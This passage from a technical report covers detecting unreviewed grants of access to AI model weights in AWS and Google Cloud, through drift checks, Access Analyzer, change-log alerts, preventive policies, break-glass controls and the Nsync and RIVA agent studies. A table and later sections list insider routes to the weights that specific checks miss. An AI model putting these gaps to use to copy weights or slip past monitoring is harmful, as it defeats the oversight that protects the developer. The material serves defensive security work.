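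If the administrator instead gave a role in an accomplice's own AWS account access to the bucket, external analysis would produce a finding for the bucket. It also examines roles as resources, so it should produce a finding if the administrator let an outside account assume the third role, but that finding would be about the role, and the reader would have to connect it with the weights. A developer can make external analysis stricter by keeping the weights in a separate account and choosing only that account as the zone of trust. It would then also produce a finding for a grant to any other account in the company.

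AWS (2025) added internal analysis in June 2025. The customer selects important resources, and the service reports each user or role inside the account or organisation that could reach them. According to AWS's *Understand how IAM Access Analyzer findings work*, the service evaluates resource policies, identity policies, permissions boundaries and central administrators' caps together. It should therefore report the third role whether the administrator edited the bucket's policy or the role's own. Customers can also select all buckets in an account, including future ones, which would cover a new bucket that held a copy of the weights.

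These policies have to be evaluated together. *Modeling the AWS Authorization Engine* (Barnett, D'Antoni and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a role called Ace that tries to read a bucket in another account. The bucket's policy grants access to Ace's account as a whole and doesn't mention Ace. AWS allows the request only if Ace's own policy also allows it, because the bucket's owner delegated the decision to Ace's account. A tool that examined only the bucket's policy couldn't determine whether Ace has access.

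Barnett and colleagues built a model of how AWS combines policies, and its results matched those of AWS's real authorisation engine in all of about 1,500 test cases. An Amazon security tool uses the model to list everyone who can reach the company's most sensitive customer data, such as payment and health records. This is good evidence that a large company can routinely compute effective permissions across many policies. The paper does not report how many unapproved readers the tool has found.

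Internal analysis does not work for organisations with more than 70,000 users and roles, and it analyses policies only once a day. AWS charges for each resource that internal analysis monitors, while external analysis is free, so a company could easily have Access Analyzer switched on without the internal analysis that would find the third role.

It also does not know the declared policy. For the weights bucket it would list the training role, the serving role and the third role, all as identities with access. Someone has to recognise which one doesn't belong, or write a short program that subtracts the declared readers:

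unapproved readers = identities with access − declared readers

This is the best scanning method that AWS's documentation supports for the running example. It uses both a computed list of effective permissions and the list that reviewers approved, whereas Config's grantee rule and Cortex's filter each lack one of the two.

### Language-model agents and faulty tools

The commands a scanner uses to read the cloud can fail without an error message. If a request for a bucket's policy returns nothing, a poorly written scanner may record that the bucket has no policy. Abuzakuk and colleagues designed RIVA, published in March 2026, for this kind of failure. It uses two agents, which are language models that can run commands. A verifier agent reads the declared files and chooses a property to check. A tool generation agent writes a command to test that property, runs it and records the result in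 a shared history. The verifier may reach a conclusion only when the history holds results from a set number of different tools, on the theory that two tools are unlikely to fail in the same way. For example, to check that a server is reachable, the agents might ping it and also send it a message.

The researchers tested RIVA on AIOpsLab, a Microsoft Research benchmark that runs small cloud applications, introduces faults and asks an agent to detect, locate or diagnose them. They compared it with ReAct, a common design in which a single agent alternates between reasoning and running commands. Both used the language model gpt-oss-120b and attempted each task five times. In some runs, the researchers made the tool for reading logs or the tool for reading performance metrics return empty text. The average success rates were:

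| Agent | All tools working | Log tool faulty | Metrics tool faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 28.0% | 25.9% | 28.6% |
| RIVA, one tool per property | 27.7% | 24.8% | 29.0% |
| RIVA, two tools per property | 43.8% | 46.7% | 53.3% |
| RIVA, three tools per property | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Requiring a second tool made a large difference. Abuzakuk and colleagues attribute most of the improvement seen when the tools work to the division of labour between the agents, but the version in the second row had the same two agents and did no better than ReAct, which counts against this explanation. Requiring three tools failed completely because the benchmark rarely offers a third way to check the same thing, and the agents kept trying until they ran out of steps.

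How well RIVA handles faulty tools is less clear. On average, it did better with a broken tool than when all its tools worked, which suggests that either the results are noisy or the tasks get easier with less text to read. On tasks that required locating a fault, broken tools cut its success rate from 40% to 20%.

The benchmark's faults are failures of running services, so these figures don't measure how often an agent would find an unapproved reader. Current models would probably score much higher than gpt-oss-120b, which dates from 2025. Still, an ordinary program can compare two lists of roles exactly, so there is little reason to use a language model for that. The more useful idea for access control is to read the same permission in two ways. A scanner could fetch the bucket's policy directly, look it up in Config's records, and alert someone if the two disagree.

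### What a person can do with the report

HashiCorp and Palo Alto Networks offer the same two responses to drift: restore the declared version, or edit the files to include the change. Editing the files is right for a good emergency fix, but it can legitimise a bad grant. Once the declared policy lists the third role, every check against that policy will pass. The edit should go through the same review as any new grant. The reviewer should know that the access is already live and should not rely only on the administrator's explanation.

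The third role also keeps its access while people investigate. For most resources this is acceptable, because removing access right away could break something. For model weights, whoever receives the report should remove the role's access first and then ask why it was there. If the grant turns out to be legitimate, a reviewer can approve it and the role can have its access back.

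## The case for acting when a permission is changed

Controllers and scanners both detect a grant by reading the cloud again after the grant has taken effect. A third approach starts from the change itself. An administrator can grant access through the web console, a command-line tool, a script or Terraform, but each of these sends a request to the provider's API, the interface programs use to give the cloud instructions. Yang and colleagues, who built Nsync on this fact, point out that AWS, Microsoft, Google and Alibaba all log these requests.

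A defender who works at the API layer needs one log to detect grants made by any route, or one barrier to block them. The log covers resources that no declared file mentions, because creating a bucket takes an API call too. Scanners can find such a bucket, but according to Yang and colleagues, keeping a full inventory means constantly querying every region and resource type. They say this is expensive, can exceed the provider's request limits and delays detection. A log entry also identifies who made the change, which comparing two policies does not reveal.

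### Picking unreviewed grants out of the log

One simple use of logs is to detect changes that people make by hand. *Detecting Manual AWS Console Actions* (Tetelman, 2019) describes a company that gave all its engineers full access to the AWS console and alerted the security team whenever one of them changed something. Tetelman preferred this to blocking the console because engineers need to work fast and some tasks are much quicker there. AWS's log had no field showing whether a call came from the console, so the company had to guess from the "user agent", a label that software attaches to its requests.

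Five years later Tetelman (2024), in *Detecting Manual AWS Actions*, called that approach misguided. The list of labels was never complete, and it missed changes that people made from the command line. The newer method requires employees to reach AWS only through the company's single sign-on service, which names each session after the employee's email address. The rule reports any call from a session with a company email address if AWS marks the call as more than a read. Changes an engineer makes by running Terraform from a laptop trigger the alert, as do changes made in the console.

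AWS marks some harmless calls as changes, so Tetelman's rule also has a long list of calls to ignore, including reading, copying and uploading files in storage buckets. This is sensible for a company with busy buckets, but at an AI developer the same alert would report a grant of access to the bucket holding the model weights and not the download that followed. The developer would need a separate alert for downloads.

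Tetelman's rule covers employees. A program with its own role, including an AI agent, could change a permission without triggering it. A stricter rule for access control reports every permission change except those that went through review:

1. Keep the calls that can alter who has access. Editing a bucket's policy is one. Others attach a policy to a role, change who may assume a role, or remove a permissions boundary.
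2. Discard a call if the deployment role made it and it matches a reviewed change. The deployment role is the identity that the company's automated pipeline uses to apply approved files.
3. Report everything that remains.

The second step has two conditions because otherwise anyone who gained control of the deployment role could grant permissions without anyone hearing about it. Matching a call to a review is easier if the log contains a reference to the review. *Design for Least Privilege*, a chapter by Barrett, Joyner and colleagues in a Google book on secure systems, explains that Google attaches a structured reference, such as a ticket number, to sensitive actions. If a support worker cites a case number when opening a customer's payment details, a program can check that the case belongs to that customer. An AI developer could similarly have its pipeline put the number of the approved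 edit in the session name. A program would then check that a second person approved the edit and that the edit contains the same policy as the call.

### The third role as a log entry

AWS's *CloudTrail record contents for management, data, and network activity events* lists the fields in a change log entry. When the administrator in the running example adds the third role to the weights bucket, the entry might contain the following details, which are invented and simplified.

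| Question | Invented log entry |
|---|---|
| Who made the call? | The session "m.keller@lab.example" |
| Through which identity? | The role "weights-account-admin" |
| What did the call do? | "PutBucketPolicy", which replaces a bucket's policy |
| On which resource? | The bucket "frontier-weights" |
| With what content? | A policy that lets the training role, the serving role and "eval-sandbox" read the bucket |
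| When? | 3 March, 21:42:10 UTC |

The call changes a bucket policy and did not come from the deployment role, so the rule keeps it, and the security team receives an alert once the log delivers the entry. The entry contains the whole new policy, not just the edit, so the alert program should subtract the two declared readers and put "eval-sandbox" at the top of the message. The team can then remove the role from the policy and ask Keller about it.

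If the administrator had attached a policy to the third role instead, the entry would identify that role and policy but not the buckets the policy grants access to. A good alert program therefore recomputes the effective permissions on the weights when such an entry appears.

The "who" field is useful only if it identifies a person, but administrators often share a role. AWS's source identity feature lets a company require people to attach a name to their session when they assume a role. *Monitor and control actions taken with assumed roles* warns that AWS doesn't control this value and that the company must control how people provide it. The sign-in system should therefore fill in the name, because administrators who enter it themselves could use someone else's.

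### How Nsync turns live changes into declared ones

After an alert, someone still has to reconcile the declared files with the cloud. Nsync, which researchers at the University of Michigan and AWS published in October 2025, automates one way of doing this. It reads the change log, identifies what changed outside Terraform, and edits the declared files to match the cloud.

Yang and colleagues call the first stage intent identification. Intent here means the overall change that a series of calls produces, not the engineer's reason for making it. Nsync removes read-only calls, keeps one successful call from each series of retries, and strips out details such as timestamps. A language model then labels each remaining call as a create, delete, update, attach or detach, and identifies the resource it affects. Matching on call names would not be reliable enough, since "CreateTags", for example,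 updates an existing resource despite its name.

Nsync then groups the labelled calls by resource and reduces each group to its lasting effect. If someone created a server, changed it twice and left it running, only the creation remains. If someone attached a disk and later detached it, the two calls cancel out.

In the second stage, a language-model agent edits the Terraform files. It can't test an edit by applying it, because that would change the live system. Terraform's preview doesn't help much either, because it treats the old files as correct and shows how to undo the live change. Nsync gives the agent a tool called "drift_report", which lists only the resources that still differ and where they appear in the files. The agent edits, checks the report and edits again. A second tool makes the agent review its edits, and the agent keeps notes on each project for later use.

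To test this, the researchers used five public Terraform projects with 47 to 1,930 resources. They took most of the changes from AWS's published runbooks, scripts for routine cloud maintenance, and wrote others by hand. For each of 372 scenarios, they deployed a project, changed the live system from a separate copy of the files, and gave the agent the resulting log and the original files. In 127 scenarios they also reversed the change, so no drift remained. A patch counted as correct if Terraform, comparing the patched files with the known final state, proposed no changes except taking over resources created outside Terraform.

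The baseline agent had the same language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and the same log, but only general tools for editing files and running commands.

| Agent | Correct on a single try | Correct at least once in three tries | Average tokens per scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 49% | 71% | 0.69 million |
| Nsync without notes from earlier runs | 76% | 95% | 0.40 million |
| Nsync | 80% | 97% | 0.47 million |

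With a single try, one patch in five was wrong. That figure is the better guide to everyday use. The researchers could pick out a correct patch among three because they already knew the right answer, which an engineer dealing with real drift does not. A current model would presumably do better than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which dates from early 2025.

Most of the improvement seems to come from the tools for editing the files. On one project, removing the drift report cut three-try accuracy from 98% to 60%, while removing intent identification left it at 98% and only raised the cost. The log still gives Nsync an advantage over agents such as RIVA, because Nsync starts with a list of what changed, while Abuzakuk and colleagues designed RIVA to choose its own queries to the live system.

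### When the declared policy adopts a bad grant

Nsync would handle the third role smoothly, but its patch would make the role declared policy once somebody merged it. Nsync would label the administrator's call as an update to the bucket, find that the live policy lists a role missing from the file, and write a patch that adds the role. The patch would be correct by the researchers' standard. After the merge, every later check against the files would pass the third role.

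The benchmark already contains changes of this kind. One scenario exempts a chosen identity from every deny rule in a bucket's policy. Another removes authentication from a web service, which leaves some of its functions open to anyone. An agent succeeds in both scenarios by writing the weaker protection into the declared files. The baseline sometimes failed because it concluded that it should fix drift by reapplying the old files, which would have been the right response to an unreviewed grant on the weights bucket.

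Yang and colleagues built Nsync on the assumption that the files should adopt every change, and they leave distinguishing changes to keep from changes to undo for future work. Their assumption fits the legitimate changes they set out to capture. A better language model wouldn't solve the remaining problem, because Nsync doesn't give the model most of the information needed to judge a grant. The labels record the type of change and the resource, but they omit who made the change and when, the parts of the log that matter most to an investigator.

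Nsync also ignores temporary changes by design. Suppose an administrator attaches a policy that lets a role read the weights, then detaches it an hour later. The two calls cancel out, so the Terraform files need no patch. That is the right result for maintaining the files, but someone may have copied the weights during that hour. A company that uses a tool like Nsync still needs an alert based on the raw log.

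A person has to review any patch that affects access, and the tool should attach the original log entry to show who made the grant and when. The tool should also put permission changes in a separate patch, because the scenarios averaged about nine changes each and the largest had 56. A reviewer checking dozens of edits to servers and networks could easily approve one extra reader along with them.

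AWS takes a similar view of drift in general. Its *From clickops to governed IaC* advises companies to decide deliberately whether to adopt or undo each change in production, and to alert the team that owns the resource by default. It suggests a time limit for reconciling emergency fixes, such as 24 hours. That limit is reasonable for a server setting, but someone with unreviewed read access could copy the model weights well within a day.

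### Refusing the change

An organisation can also stop the grant from taking effect at all. The service control policies described earlier, which cap what users and roles in an account can do, can refuse permission changes from everyone except the deployment role. For the weights bucket, the rule would be:

refuse if (the call changes the bucket's policy) ∧ (caller ≠ deployment role) ∧ (caller ≠ break-glass role)

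AWS's *General examples* (2025) includes a rule of this form that protects a chosen role from ten kinds of change, including new policies and edits to the list of who may assume it, and exempts one named administrator role. AWS applies a similar rule itself, given in *Managed policies for your organization*, to protect a set of managed roles from everyone except a single management role. AWS's *Elective controls with preventive behavior* lists a ready-made control that disallows changes to storage bucket policies.

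With the rule in place, AWS refuses the administrator's edit whether it comes from the console, the command line or Terraform. According to AWS's *Service control policies (SCPs)*, however, these policies do not apply to the organisation's management account. The log can record the refused call, so the security team could set an alert on refusals and learn that somebody had tried to add a reader, even though the reader never got access.

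The exemption belongs to a role, so anyone who can assume that role inherits it. The developer therefore has to protect the deployment and break-glass roles as carefully as the bucket, and must also protect the lists of who may assume them.

A service control policy doesn't apply to people in outside accounts, so it can't block access that a bucket's policy grants them. AWS closed this gap in November 2024 by adding resource control policies, which limit the permissions anyone can have on a resource. AWS (2024) gave the example of a rule that keeps everyone outside the organisation away from its buckets, whatever the individual bucket policies allow.

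The third role belongs to the developer's own organisation, so AWS's example wouldn't stop it. A stricter cap could name the only two roles allowed to read the weights. If the administrator then managed to edit the bucket's policy, the result would be:

effective readers = {training, serving, third} ∩ {training, serving} = {training, serving}

The edit would succeed but give the third role no access. This protects against mistakes in the rule that blocks edits, and against grants made before that rule existed. AWS's *Resource control policies (RCPs)* notes that these caps do not affect resources in the management account, so the weights shouldn't be kept in that account. Someone also has to update the cap whenever reviewers approve a new reader, or AWS will refuse that reader.

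An organisation-level rule that refuses too much can lock people out of services they need, which is worse than the time wasted by an overly broad alert. AWS strongly recommends testing both kinds of policy on a few accounts before applying them to a whole organisation. Tetelman's company chose alerts over refusals to keep its engineers productive, but it was protecting an ordinary cloud estate. A developer can apply the refusal only to the weights bucket and the roles that can reach it, and use alerts elsewhere.

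### Zero Touch Prod

Google has applied the preventive view far beyond cloud permissions. *Zero Touch Prod* (Czapiński and Wolafka, 2019) presents it as a rule for the systems that run Google's live services. Every change must be made by automation, validated beforehand by software, or made through an audited break-glass mechanism. The risks the paper describes include an engineer mistyping the name of a server cluster and a malicious engineer bringing down a service.

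They support the rule with a calculation about how many people have dangerous access. Suppose a team of 14 engineers runs each service, and each engineer has a 0.1% chance of causing a major outage by mistake. The chance of at least one such outage is:

for one team: 1 − 0.999¹⁴ ≈ 1.4%

for 100 teams, or 1,400 engineers: 1 − 0.999¹⁴⁰⁰ ≈ 75%

The risk of deliberate harm grows with the number of people who can change a permission alone. If 20 administrators could each add a reader to the weights bucket, then assuming each had a 0.1% chance of being willing to do so maliciously, the chance that at least one was willing would be about 2%. If a grant needed two willing people, and their willingness were independent, the chance would be about 0.02%. The second figure is too low because real accomplices recruit each other, but requiring a second person should still reduce the risk considerably.

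Google enforces this partly through "safe proxies", programs that stand between engineers and live systems. A case study in Google's book on secure systems describes one that runs administrative commands. Before running an engineer's command, the proxy logs it, checks that the engineer belongs to an approved group and, if the command is sensitive, waits for approval from someone in a second group. The target systems refuse direct connections except in break-glass emergencies, so engineers cannot normally bypass the proxy.

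The proxy costs money to maintain and can itself fail or be attacked. Google says it limits the damage from an attack by never running requests under the proxy's own role.

The evidence for Zero Touch Prod concerns reliability more than theft. Google's engineers estimated from a sample of outage reports that the approach could have prevented or mitigated about 13% of the outages in scope. That may justify the expense, but it doesn't measure how many unreviewed grants the approach stopped.

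### The emergency exception

The main objection to refusing changes is that emergencies require a way to bypass the refusal, and an attacker will use it too. An administrator who can't edit the bucket's policy directly can declare an emergency, assume the break-glass role and make the same edit. Barrett and colleagues warn that without a strong culture of auditing, reviews can become "rubber stamps" and break-glass use can become routine. Break-glass use can also be hard to review. If it gives an engineer a general-purpose session on a server, the log may record that the session began without showing clearly what the engineer did.

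Advocates reply that a well-run organisation makes so few exceptions that people can inspect every one. Google (2024) reports that emergency grants for its most critical ("foundational") services are so rare that a security team audits each one. Engineers request these emergency powers for a limited time, typically less than a day, and for sufficiently sensitive services they must cite an ongoing emergency.

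Google keeps the number low by treating each exception as a sign that its ordinary tools lack something. If engineers repeatedly need emergency access for the same task, someone builds a safe command for it. Czapiński and Wolafka also suggest counting how often people use emergency procedures when there is no emergency. A new AI company won't have spent years building such tools. If its researchers need special access every day, its reviewers will soon approve requests without reading them.

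Who reviews the access also matters. Barrett and colleagues note that a teammate has the context to notice when a colleague keeps using emergency access on an unusual resource, but may also be that colleague's friend. Google generally has teams review their own use of emergency access, often weekly, and has a central group look for security breaches across the company.

Even a perfect audit comes too late for model weights if it happens after the access. Google's stronger safeguard is to require another person to approve access to foundational services beforehand, even in an emergency. Google makes an exception so that it can recover if it locks itself out of its own systems. It keeps the keys for these emergency server logins offline on tamper-resistant hardware and logs a full transcript of each session.

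An AI developer can copy this arrangement more easily for its weights bucket than for its whole cloud, because fixing an outage rarely requires granting new read access to the weights. The break-glass role should require a second person's approval, expire within hours and trigger an alert as soon as anyone assumes it.

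## Which grants each method would miss

Editing the weights bucket's policy is the most obvious way for an administrator to let an accomplice copy a model, and the easiest to detect. The administrator could also add the accomplice to a group that already has access, let another role assume an approved one, copy the weights elsewhere, or create an administrator account on the cluster that runs the model. Most of these methods leave the bucket's policy as the reviewers approved it.

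The table shows which of four kinds of comparison would reveal each route. The entries depend on four assumptions: the declared files contain the whole bucket policy, the text rule contains the approved list of readers, someone subtracts the declared readers from the list of effective readers, and the log alert reports every unreviewed permission change in the developer's AWS accounts.

| Route to the weights | Declared files against live objects | Rule on the bucket policy's text | List of effective readers | Change log alert |
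|---|---|---|---|---|
| An administrator edits the bucket's policy | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| An administrator adds someone to an approved group | Depends on setup | No | Depends on setup | Depends on setup |
| An administrator lets another role assume an approved role | Depends on setup | No | Depends on setup | Yes |
| Someone copies the weights to a new bucket with its own policy | No | Depends on setup | Depends on setup | Yes |
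| Someone gets an administrator account on the cluster or code repository | Depends on setup | No | No | Depends on setup |

### A live edit to the bucket's policy

An AWS bucket has one policy, so a file that declares it covers every reader the policy names, and an extra role shows up as a difference. In Google's cloud, whether an extra grant shows up depends on how the engineers wrote the declaration. As with Config Connector, an entry can cover the whole policy or just one grant. Pulumi's *BucketIAMMember* (2026), a reference page for a competitor to Terraform, also describes a middle option that sets the full list of members for a single role, which is Google's term for a bundle of permissions.

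The middle option can miss access granted through a different bundle. If the policy files list everyone who holds the "read files" bundle, an extra holder counts as drift. But the administrator could give the accomplice another bundle that also includes reading, and the declared list would still match.

AWS buckets can also grant access through access control lists, an older mechanism, and through access points, which are separate endpoints with their own policies. External analysis checks both, according to AWS's *IAM Access Analyzer supported resource types for external and internal access*. A text rule that reads only the bucket's policy would miss a change to either, and a log alert needs to include the calls that change them.

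### A new member of an approved group

Suppose the reviewers have approved a group of AWS users whose policy lets its members read the weights. The administrator then adds an accomplice to the group. Neither the bucket's policy nor the group's policy changes, so checking those two documents for changes would miss the accomplice's new access.

The declared files can reveal an accomplice added to a group, depending on how they describe membership. Pulumi's *GroupMembership* (2026) describes an entry that lists all of a group's users, so an extra user counts as a difference from the declared policy. It recommends another kind of entry for engineers who don't want exclusive control of the list, and that kind would leave the accomplice in place.

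AWS Config has a ready-made rule that checks for missing group memberships rather than unwanted ones. AWS's *iam-user-group-membership-check* describes a rule that fails users who belong to no group, or to none of the groups on a given list. It would miss the accomplice joining the weights group, because joining a group can only help a user pass.

Access Analyzer's internal analysis should do better, because it reports users individually. But if the developer's list of approved readers includes every current member of the group, filtering out the approved readers will also remove the finding about the accomplice.

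By default, Google's equivalent, Policy Analyzer, lists only the group, not its members. With group expansion turned on, it lists at most 1,000 members per group, and Google Cloud says the tool expands groups inside other groups only if the person running the query has permission to see them.

Many companies keep their groups in a separate sign-in service, where membership determines who can take on an AWS role, so AWS doesn't hold the membership list. Access Analyzer would report the same approved role before and after the accomplice joined, and AWS's log would contain no permission change. The first evidence in AWS might be a session under an unfamiliar name. To detect the membership change itself, the developer needs the sign-in service's log or a regular comparison of its groups with a declared list of members.

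### A role that can assume an approved role

The administrator could also add a role called "eval-sandbox" to the training role's trust policy, which lists who may assume that role. Anyone using eval-sandbox could then switch to the training role and read the weights. If the files declare the training role, Terraform will normally show this edit, because the trust policy is part of the role's entry.

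The trust policy may already trust the whole account and leave the account's other policies to determine who can assume the role. The administrator can then leave the trust policy unchanged and just attach a policy to eval-sandbox that lets it assume the role. Terraform may not detect an extra policy on a role.

Terraform can miss policies that have no entry in its configuration because of a design change in the plug-in that connects it to AWS. *Exclusive Relationship Management Resources* (jar-b, 2024) explains that the plug-in originally let engineers list a role's policies inside the role's own entry, and could remove any policy missing from the list. Its developers then moved towards a separate entry for each policy, which is easier to maintain but doesn't detect policies without an entry. The proposal adds an "exclusive" entry that lists every policy a role should have, so Terraform's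 plan shows any extra policy and applying the plan removes it.

The proposal has separate exclusive entries for policies written directly into a role and for standalone policies attached to it. A developer that uses only one of them would miss grants made through the other kind of policy. Neither entry helps if the administrator created eval-sandbox by hand and no file mentions it.

Access Analyzer's internal analysis does not support roles as resources, and its external analysis ignores access from within the zone of trust. So neither analysis reports that eval-sandbox can assume the training role, and the bucket's list of readers would probably still contain only the training and serving roles.

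Google's Policy Analyzer can detect access gained by impersonating a service account (Google's identity for a program). It first finds the service accounts that can reach a resource, then runs another query for each one to find out who can impersonate it. Google Cloud describes this analysis as very computationally intensive. The option is off by default and unavailable in the web console.

A developer could do the same calculation for AWS. Let R₀ be the identities that can read the bucket directly. Each further step adds the identities that can assume one already in the set:

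Rₙ₊₁ = Rₙ ∪ {identities that can assume a member of Rₙ}

In the example, R₀ contains the training and serving roles. R₁ adds eval-sandbox and anyone approved to assume the two roles. R₂ adds everyone who can assume eval-sandbox. The calculation ends when a step adds nobody, and the developer then compares the final set with the approved people and programs.

The log alert should report both versions of this attack, since each requires a call that changes a permission. The cap that allows only the training and serving roles to read the weights would not stop either version, because AWS attributes the request to the training role.

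### Copies of the weights and other unmanaged resources

Terraform checks only the cloud resources it already tracks, so if someone copies the weights to a new bucket, its report can be accurate about the original and still miss the copy. HashiCorp's *Continuous validation* acknowledges that drift detection would also miss users that somebody created by hand.

Some commercial drift tools have this limit too. According to Yang and colleagues, Spacelift handles drift in managed resources but not resources created outside the files.

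An inventory scan starts from the cloud instead:

unmanaged buckets = buckets in the cloud − buckets in the declared files

The check would miss grants on any resource that isn't in the inventory. AWS Config works region by region, so a developer that records only the regions it normally uses would miss a bucket in another one. AWS explains that an Access Analyzer internal analyser set to a single account considers only the users and roles in that account. Detecting a reader in another of the company's accounts would require an organisation-wide analyser or external analysis.

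HashiCorp has narrowed the gap with a search feature in Terraform 1.14. An engineer writes a query for one type of resource, and Terraform lists the matching objects in the cloud and can generate configuration entries for them. According to HashiCorp's *Terraform search and import*, the feature supported only some AWS resource types at release, and it runs only when someone starts it. The example query looks for running virtual machines in one region tagged "unmanaged", a tag that someone hiding a copy of the weights would not add. A security query should instead list every bucket and subtract the declared ones.

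Importing the results also needs care. The feature is meant to bring forgotten resources under Terraform's control, so a team working through a long list could import the copied bucket and its readers into the declared policy.

Finding a new bucket is also easier than knowing what it contains. In an account with thousands of buckets, one called "tmp-logs-7" won't attract much attention, although 2 TB of data in it might. A developer can avoid having to guess by keeping the weights in a dedicated account and treating any undeclared storage there as an incident.

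Someone could also copy the weights somewhere other than a bucket, such as a snapshot of a virtual machine's disk, a shared file system or a container registry, which holds packaged software. External analysis covers all three, but AWS does not list any of them for internal analysis, so a colleague's access to such a copy would produce no finding.

Copying the weights into an existing bucket is even harder to detect. Suppose the whole research staff can read a declared "scratch" bucket, and someone with approved access to the weights copies them there. No permission changes and no new resource appears, so every comparison in the table finds no drift. The change log won't record the copy unless the developer has turned on logging for individual file reads and writes, which AWS leaves off by default. To address this, the developer needs to monitor the data or prevent the approved roles from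 writing to widely readable storage.

### Administrators of the cluster or the code repository

The software that serves the model often runs in a Kubernetes cluster, which has its own accounts and permissions, and reads the weights through the approved serving role. Someone with an administrator account on the cluster can read the weights by opening a session inside the serving software or starting another program under the same identity. In AWS, this access appears only as the serving role using permissions that reviewers approved.

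Cloud policy tools mostly miss access granted inside a Kubernetes cluster. Google Cloud states that Policy Analyzer does not support the access rules inside its Kubernetes service. AWS's internal analysis evaluates AWS policies, so for the weights bucket it would report the serving role but not the people who control the programs using that role.

A GitOps controller such as Flux compares declared objects with their live versions in the cluster, so it will detect an edit to a declared access rule. But Flux will miss a new rule that an administrator creates by hand, because it has no declared object to compare it with. It also won't prune the rule, because it only prunes objects it applied.

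If enabled, Argo CD's *Orphaned Resources Monitoring* can warn about objects in a namespace (a named section of a cluster) that belong to no declared application. Kubernetes access rules that apply to the whole cluster sit outside any namespace, so the feature would miss them, including the rule that gives an accomplice the most power. Operators can also exclude objects by name, using patterns that may match more than they intended.

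A code repository raises a similar problem. An accomplice with an administrator account there might change the training software to send the weights elsewhere, and the pipeline would then run it under an approved role. If the account can switch off mandatory review, the accomplice doesn't need a second person's approval.

For both systems, the developer has to declare who the administrators are, compare that list with the live accounts, and send the system's own log to the security team. The cloud's change log covers at most part of this, such as a change to which AWS identities can enter a cluster, and won't record an ordinary promotion inside the repository.

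### Policy text and effective permissions

Someone can gain access to the weights while every file describing the bucket stays the same. Suppose eval-sandbox has an approved policy that lets it read all buckets in the account, and a central cap keeps everyone except the training and serving roles away from the weights. If a central administrator removes the cap, the effective readers change as follows:

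before: {training, serving, eval-sandbox} ∩ {training, serving} = {training, serving}

after: {training, serving, eval-sandbox}

The bucket's policy and eval-sandbox's policy still match their declared versions. Comparing files would reveal the change only if the files also declared the cap, which a different team may maintain elsewhere.

Google Cloud has a similar problem, because permissions granted on a folder or organisation also apply to the projects and buckets below it. An administrator could grant read access on a folder without changing the bucket's own policy. A Policy Analyzer query limited to the bucket's project would miss that grant because it doesn't examine policies above the project, so the query has to cover the whole organisation.

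The policy text can also change without changing who has access. An engineer might split one statement into two, or an administrator might add eval-sandbox to the bucket's policy while the cap still blocks it. A comparison of effective permissions correctly shows no new reader in either case.

The blocked grant still deserves an alert, because it will start working as soon as someone lifts the cap, and it may show that an administrator has already tried to get around review. Comparing text finds such grants, while comparing effective permissions finds access that no single document reveals, so I would not treat the two comparisons as substitutes.

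Calculated permissions can also be wrong. Google Cloud says Policy Analyzer doesn't account for deny policies, so it can list people whose access a deny policy blocks. This wastes an investigator's time but is otherwise safe. It also doesn't account for the access control lists on storage buckets, so it can omit people who do have access, which is worse for a developer protecting model weights.

### Grants that reviewers approved

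All these methods treat the declared policy as correct. If a reviewer approves an edit that adds eval-sandbox to the bucket's readers, the files and the cloud match, so there is no drift to detect. This is true whether the reviewer was careless, misled by the stated reason or part of the plot.

Drift detection would also miss access that was too broad from the start. If the approved policy lets every role in the account read the bucket, an administrator can create another role that reads it without contradicting the policy. If a bad grant existed before the company adopted declared files, the first import may have copied it into them.

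Detecting these grants requires a different check, such as a periodic review in which someone responsible for the weights confirms that each reader still needs access. Download logs can also help, since they may show an approved reader copying far more than the job requires.

### Planting test grants

The table can't show what a particular company would detect, because many of its entries depend on setup. The company could find out by planting harmless grants of each kind and counting how many of them its monitoring reports to a responsible person.

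The tests needn't expose the weights:

1. For the bucket's policy, add a role that nobody can assume.
2. For the group, add a user with no password or access keys.
3. For the indirect route, let a role that nobody can assume take on the training role.
4. For the copy, fill a new bucket with random data and give a test role access to it.
5. For the cluster, give administrator rights to a username that doesn't exist and that nobody else can create.

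Running the first test on the real weights bucket can show whether anyone has set the scanner to monitor that bucket, while a decoy can show only that the scanner works. The people who receive the alerts shouldn't know when a test will happen, and someone else should keep a list of the planted grants and remove them afterwards.

Testing one grant of each kind is enough to expose a gap in the design, such as a scanner that never reads group membership. Finding unreliable alerts takes more tests. If a company plants 10 independent grants of one kind and receives alerts for all of them, the true miss rate could still be as high as 26% at the 95% confidence level. If it plants 30 and receives alerts for all 30, the upper limit falls to about 10%.

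Such a test could build on published research. *Cloudstrike* proposes injecting security faults into cloud systems, using a library based on security best practices and earlier observations. Yang and colleagues planted drift, but only to test how well Nsync could repair the files afterwards. They sometimes had to repair the infrastructure by hand when resetting it between changes, a problem a new test could also face.

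Neither gives a detection rate for each of the five routes to the weights, so a developer that wants to know its own coverage will probably have to run the test itself.

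## How quickly a grant made outside review would surface

A company that plants test grants can also measure how long each one takes to reach a responsible person. This delay, the time to surface, has four parts:

time to surface = wait for a check + processing + delivery + time for a person to read and understand the alert

In the running example, the administrator added the third role to the weights bucket at 21:42. If the developer relies on an alert from the change log, there is no wait for a check, because the edit itself creates a log entry. The entry might reach the alert program at 21:47, and the program would pick out the third role within seconds. The grant surfaces after 13 minutes if an on-call engineer reads the alert at 21:55, but after more than 11 hours if the alert goes to an inbox that nobody opens until 9:00.

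A scanner that runs at 3:00 and reports to the same inbox would do just as well, since its report would also be waiting at 9:00. Replacing a daily scan with a log alert therefore gains little overnight unless someone is on call.

### Where the time goes

The wait for a check depends mostly on a schedule, which can be irregular. HCP Terraform, HashiCorp's hosted service, times the next check from the latest check or applied change, whichever is more recent. In HashiCorp's example, checks run every 24 hours, so a workspace (a set of resources that Terraform manages together) that applied a change 4 hours ago gets its next check in 20 hours. If engineers apply changes several times a day, the scheduled check may never run, but an engineer who reads an ordinary plan would still notice the third role. A failed run is a bigger problem, because HCP Terraform then pauses its checks until a later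 run succeeds.

Processing time depends on how many events a rule combines and how long a period it covers. According to Google Cloud's *Understand rule detection delays*, Google evaluates single-event rules in near real time but runs rules that combine several events in batches, usually every 10 minutes or every hour. For rules that cover more than 48 hours of events, the interval is a tenth of the period covered, so a rule covering ten days runs once a day. An alert for "someone changed the bucket's policy" will therefore usually arrive sooner than one for "someone changed the bucket's policy and then downloaded a lot of data". The second rule would raise fewer false alarms, but it can't trigger an alert until the download has begun.

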